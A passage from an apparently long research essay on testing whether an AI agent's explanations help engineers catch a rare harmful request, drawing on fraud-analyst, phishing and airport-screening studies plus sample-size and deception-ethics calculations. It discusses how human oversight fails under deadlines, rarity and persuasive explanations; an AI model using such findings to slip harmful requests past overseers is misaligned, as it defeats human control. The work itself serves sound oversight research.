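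The alien experiment seems to count against the objection, but its evidence that a clock changes the ranking of the three forms of AI help is suggestive at best. Without clocks, the three did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. With clocks, people who saw the advice first were faster and overrelied more than the others. But Swaroop and colleagues tested the groups with and without clocks separately, and a difference can be significant in one group and not the other by chance. It is better to test whether the clock changes the gap between two forms of help. On their published averages, the gap in overreliance between advice first and answer first grew from 5 percentage points without a clock to 15 with one, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24). Overreliance with advice first went from 9 points below the random mix to 15 points above it (p ≈ 0.01), but their first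 experiment showed no such reversal.

Haduong and Smith's study of fake reviews tested explanations more directly, and its results were also mixed. Written reasons no longer improved reliance under pressure, but they still gave the highest overall accuracy.

### A fraud study that researchers ran twice

A closer test comes from an online retailer that uses a model to score each payment for fraud risk. The system approves or declines the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to human analysts, much as an unsure agent sends a deference query. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021) tested whether explanations of the score helped three of these professional analysts. Adding the score to the payment data made them much less accurate, but adding explanations as well recovered much of the loss.

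In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same analysts and made it more realistic. Fraud made up 15% of the cases, as in the real queue, instead of 50%. Analysts could also pass a case to a senior colleague. The main score was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Under the values the researchers chose, approving a fraudulent payment cost 3.75 times as much as blocking an honest one of the same size. They also added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed random facts about the payment, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in its timestamp.

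| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and one of three real explanations | 9.7–11.6% | 80.9–83.2% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

The benefit of explanations had disappeared. None of the real explanations significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy compared with the score alone, and taken together they made analysts slower. Analysts felt sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with real explanations and 24% without, even though the explanations did not significantly improve their decisions.

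The new scoring can't fully account for the change, because explanations no longer improved accuracy either. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the realistic share of fraud changed what the analysts expected. But they changed several things at once and had only three analysts. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results.

The ranking by speed, however, was the same in both studies. Analysts were slowest with the data alone, faster with explanations and fastest with the score. The objection therefore applies to only some rankings, and a company choosing an explanation cannot know beforehand whether it applies to the one it is relying on.

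### Sampling situations as well as people

A tightly controlled experiment can have *internal validity* without *ecological validity*. Internal validity is how soundly a study shows that one thing caused another. Ecological validity, as most researchers now use the term, is how well the result holds in the everyday setting it is meant to describe.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the term "ecological validity" to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it more narrowly. He meant how well a cue predicts the thing a person wants to know, according to Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. For example, if migrations tested on old copies usually go wrong, the age of the copy has high ecological validity in his sense.

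Brunswik argued that researchers choose their participants carefully but then generalise to situations they never sampled. He wanted them to draw situations at random from the environment, or at least to preserve its features, an approach he called *representative design*. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations from her real life. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) argues that economists, too, should use participants and situations that represent those to which the results will apply.

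Brunswik also objected to experiments that combine every level of one factor with every level of another, because some combinations never occur in life. If an agent's explanations tend to be vague when it is wrong, an experimenter who writes equally fluent explanations for good and bad requests removes a warning sign that real overseers could use. Raees and Papangelis raise a similar concern that studies with simulated AI may not reproduce how a real system and its users behave. It would be better to take harmful requests and their original explanations from an agent's own records.

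Representative design is hard to apply fully to rare dangers. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a participant would have to review 1,000 randomly sampled requests, on average, to see one harmful request. Researchers therefore have to insert the harmful request themselves, and the most they can do is keep it rare enough that participants don't expect it.

### One study, worked through

Suppose a research team wants to know whether an agent's explanations help engineers catch a harmful request, and whether a deadline changes the answer. The team invites engineers to a one-hour study and tells them it is about how people work with coding agents, which is true but doesn't reveal what the team will measure. Each engineer supervises an agent in a test environment and approves or refuses about 60 routine requests.

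**The critical event.** At a random point in the session, one request is harmful. It might be a migration that would delete a column the company added recently. The trial run used a three-week-old copy of the data, made before the column existed, and the log shows the copy's date. As in Anthropic's experiment with testers, the team changes only the text on the screen, so approving the request does no damage. Choosing the point at random lets the team measure whether detection falls during a session and distinguish people who are tired from people who click quickly.

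The team needs many different harmful requests, because a single one might be unusually easy or hard. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent hospital staff ten fake phishing emails. The share who clicked the link ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email. With 30 harmful requests and 1,500 engineers, 50 people would see each request.

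A computer randomly gives each engineer either the agent's explanation or a neutral text of the same length, such as a general description of how migrations work. Because both take equally long to read, any difference in decisions should come from the explanation's content. The neutral text has to be dull but not absurd. The fraud analysts gave the information they had much lower ratings when explanations listed irrelevant facts, and an engineer who saw similar facts might become suspicious.

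Comparing the explanation with neutral text shows whether the explanation's content helps. Adding a third group that sees no text would show whether giving an explanation is better than giving none, once the time spent reading it is counted. That comparison is more practical because it matches the choice a company usually faces.

The team sets the deadline from a pilot in which other engineers get the same requests, know that something may be wrong and have no time limit. Suppose most of them need 20 seconds to read either text, two minutes to check the log with the explanation's help and six minutes without it. A three-minute deadline then gives people time to check the log only if they have the explanation. The pilot also shows how many people can find the problem at all. Guo and colleagues recommend piloting without explanations as well, so that researchers can choose explanations that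 tell people something they don't already know.

The team can't base its deadline on reading times from another study. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding explanations raised the median time on a page by about 6%, from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, in a sample of 128 people. In another sample of 63, with the same materials on the same platform, it raised the time by 80% to 158%, depending on the page. A deadline based on the first sample could have given people like those in the second too little time to read.

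The clock should start when the request appears, because a real overseer gets no untimed reading. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* started it only after the explanation had finished loading. The team also has to decide what happens when time runs out. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the evidence and explanation disappeared and participants had to choose. A real deference query has a default action, so in this study a request that times out is blocked, and the team counts timeouts separately from refusals.

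Half of the engineers, the untimed arm, get the same request with no deadline. They can't be the same people who work under the deadline, because the habit of hurrying carries over. The team pays by the hour so that nobody gains by finishing early.

Participants don't learn whether a decision was right until the debriefing. If an engineer approves the migration, the agent keeps reporting normal progress. Participants use the practice requests only to learn how the screen works, because even a few scored examples can change how much people trust an AI.

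A financial penalty for approving harmful requests would tell participants what to look for. The team can instead tie a bonus to the state of the project at the end, with a large deduction for damaged customer data and a small one for unfinished work. This makes one mistake cost participants more than the other without mentioning dangerous requests.

**Scoring.** People could catch every harmful request by refusing everything, so some engineers should get a harmless version of the migration, tested on this morning's copy. Let *D* be the share of harmful requests that people refuse, *R* the share of harmless ones they refuse, *q* the share of real requests that are harmful, *H* the cost of a wrong approval and *B* the cost of a wrong refusal. Then

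average cost per request = *q* × (1 − *D*) × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *R* × *B*.

Suppose one migration in 50 is harmful, a wrong approval loses 200 hours and a wrong refusal loses 4. With the neutral text, people refuse 13.6% of harmful migrations and 3% of harmless ones, so the average loss is 3.6 hours per migration. An explanation that raised the refusal of harmful migrations to 25% would reduce that loss only if people refused fewer than about 15% of harmless ones.

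### How many people it needs

The team can take its baseline from Anthropic's experiment, in which 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. Suppose that the smallest improvement worth finding is a rise to 25%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists, called 80% *power*, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

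7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

This comes to 184 people per group, or 187 with a slightly more accurate version of the formula. So 374 people are enough to compare the explanation with the neutral text under a single time condition.

Testing whether a deadline changes the explanation's effect takes about four times as many people. Suppose the explanation raises detection by 11.4 points without a deadline and has no effect with one. The team has to estimate the improvement with and without a deadline and subtract one estimate from the other, which doubles the variance. Each of the four groups then needs about 374 people, or about 1,500 in all. If the deadline only halved the benefit, the change to detect would be half as large and the study would need about 6,000 people. A study the size of Anthropic's, with 1,053 people in four groups, would have only about a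 65% chance of detecting the full 11.4-point change.

These numbers cover only engineers who see the harmful migration. Another 100 or so in each group could see the harmless one. If the true refusal rate for harmless migrations were 5%, a sample of that size would usually be enough to rule out 15%, the rate at which the explanation no longer has a net benefit.

Ordinary experiments need fewer people because each person decides about many wrong recommendations. But answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, so ten answers from one person tell researchers less than one answer from each of ten people. If *n* people each give *m* answers and the correlation between two answers from the same person is *ρ*, the data are worth about

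*n* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, ten answers from one person are worth 2.7, and 70 people per group could replace 187. Fifty answers are worth only 3.2, and no number of answers from one person is worth more than 3.3.

With a lower correlation, repetition helps much more. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied airport screeners spotting fake weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Their figures imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between a screener's answers on any two images. Ten images per screener would then be worth more than eight independent answers, and 22 screeners per group would be enough.

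However, an engineer who has seen nine harmful requests in an hour is looking for the tenth, so a study with the smaller sample would measure how people behave when harm is common.

### Money, deception and scarce experts

Swaroop and colleagues paid each participant $7, so their second experiment, with 316 people, cost about $2,200 in basic pay. If an engineer's hour costs $60, hiring 1,500 engineers for an hour each would cost $90,000, and each would give one important answer.

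The design also involves deception. Participants agree to a study of work with coding agents, then see a false request meant to test whether they notice. The usual justification is that the behaviour can't be measured if participants know about the test, the false request does no harm, and participants learn the truth afterwards and can withdraw their data. The debriefing may still upset people, because most will learn that they approved something dangerous, so it should also tell them how many others did the same.

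After the debriefing, participants know the trick and may tell their colleagues. This matters most for experts, because there are few of them. A company with 40 database engineers can run the study only once, with 20 in each of two groups. A study of that size would reliably show an improvement only if the detection rate rose from 13.6% to at least about 55%.

With so few experts, researchers have to collect many decisions from each. Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned payments, rather than analysts, to conditions and collected 500 decisions per condition from three people. This works well for fraud, where 15% of queued cases are fraudulent. For rarer harm, researchers would have to spread the tests over months of ordinary work.

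### Tests hidden in ordinary work

Airports already run such tests. In *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Buser and colleagues analysed four years of data from one European airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million such images. Fake threats appeared in 2.9% of the bags. The screeners are doing their real jobs, and as far as they know, any bag might hold a real bomb.

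Buser and colleagues compared these results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the fake images also did better in the covert tests. But they caught a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, so a 90% detection rate on the fake images doesn't imply a 90% rate on real weapons. This gives some support to the idea that rankings carry over when performance levels don't, although the rankings here are of people, not explanations.

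Fake threats inserted into images of bags don't reproduce the absence of feedback, because the machine immediately shows screeners whether a threat was fake. They also make threats appear more often, which is part of their purpose. And screeners who learn that an image contains no fake threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

Simulated phishing comes closer to a rare deference query. Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of tests on 19,789 employees of a San Diego hospital system. Each employee received one fake phishing email in each month of testing, on top of their normal mail. A computer assigned them to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page. In the fifth, they saw an ordinary error message and never learned that they had failed a test, so this group had no outcome feedback.

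Trained employees clicked on a share of the emails that was 1.7 percentage points lower than the share for untrained employees. A study of a few hundred people would probably have missed a difference that small. With nearly 4,000 people in each group, Ho and colleagues could show that the difference was real, and that training affected clicks much less than which email people received.

Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found that such training works well. Ho and colleagues think one reason for the difference is that laboratory volunteers read the material, for 15 minutes in one earlier study. At the hospital, more than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds. An explanation could fail in the same way, because a paid participant reads it as part of the task, while an engineer has to interrupt other work to read it. A study should therefore record whether people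 opened and read the explanation, as well as what they decided.

A company could test explanations by having its agent occasionally send a false request with a randomly chosen explanation. If nobody learns the result, each person can be tested more than once without knowing it. With two tests per person and a correlation of 0.3 between them, about 970 engineers would provide as much information as the 1,500 in the one-hour study. It would also seem to the engineers that their employer's real data was at risk, which a study cannot reproduce by paying participants.

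Such tests can cause problems that a laboratory study doesn't. An engineer might spend an afternoon investigating a danger that doesn't exist, or wake a colleague to ask for help, so someone has to be ready to step in. Engineers who know that some requests are fake may also dismiss a real one as a test. A manager could use the results against people who failed.

The hospital's arrangements show one way to handle consent. Employees knew there would be phishing tests but not when, and the hospital assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. The researchers received only anonymous data. An ethics board ruled that their analysis was not research on human subjects, because the hospital had already collected the data for its own purposes. The only debriefing was the training pages. A company that introduced false requests just to study explanations would have a weaker case for skipping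 consent. It could ask engineers to agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests.

### Which conditions matter most

Few teams can afford to reproduce every condition, so it helps to know which omissions do the most damage. The table ranks them by how much the evidence suggests that leaving them out distorts results:

| Condition | What a study without it can get wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
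| Harm is rare | Radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half of the cases were cancers, but 30% in normal work | Strong for how often people miss things, thin for explanations |
| A deadline | Overreliance was 18 points lower without one when advice came first, and written reasons looked more helpful | Moderate, with some conflicting results |
| No outcome feedback | Feedback teaches people to distrust a model that is often wrong, which overseers can't learn without it | Moderate, but little sign that it changes what explanations do |
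| A single decision | Overreliance averaged about 7 points above its starting level in one long session | Weak, from 47 people |
| Large losses | Higher pay reduced overreliance in mazes, but a deadly disease in the story increased it in a diagnosis task | Weak and contradictory |

Rarity comes first because its effect is large and appears in real work. It could also reverse a comparison, as the mammogram study with AI suggests. But few experiments have varied both rarity and explanations, so rarity's effect on the ranking of explanations is partly a guess.

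The evidence for including a deadline is more direct, because Haduong and Smith varied explanations and time pressure together. The deadline ranks second because in other experiments time pressure had little effect or made people rely on AI less. A study of requests that can wait should leave it out.

Large losses rank low because researchers know little about them, since nobody has tested explanations on people who stood to lose a great deal. However, a team can score some errors as worse than others at no extra expense, and can even rescore old experiments if the published results list wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

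Withholding feedback is also free, so a team with a small budget could do that, score some errors as worse than others, and spend its money on showing each person one harmful request among many harmless ones. It would add the deadline groups only after that, because they quadruple the number of people it has to recruit.
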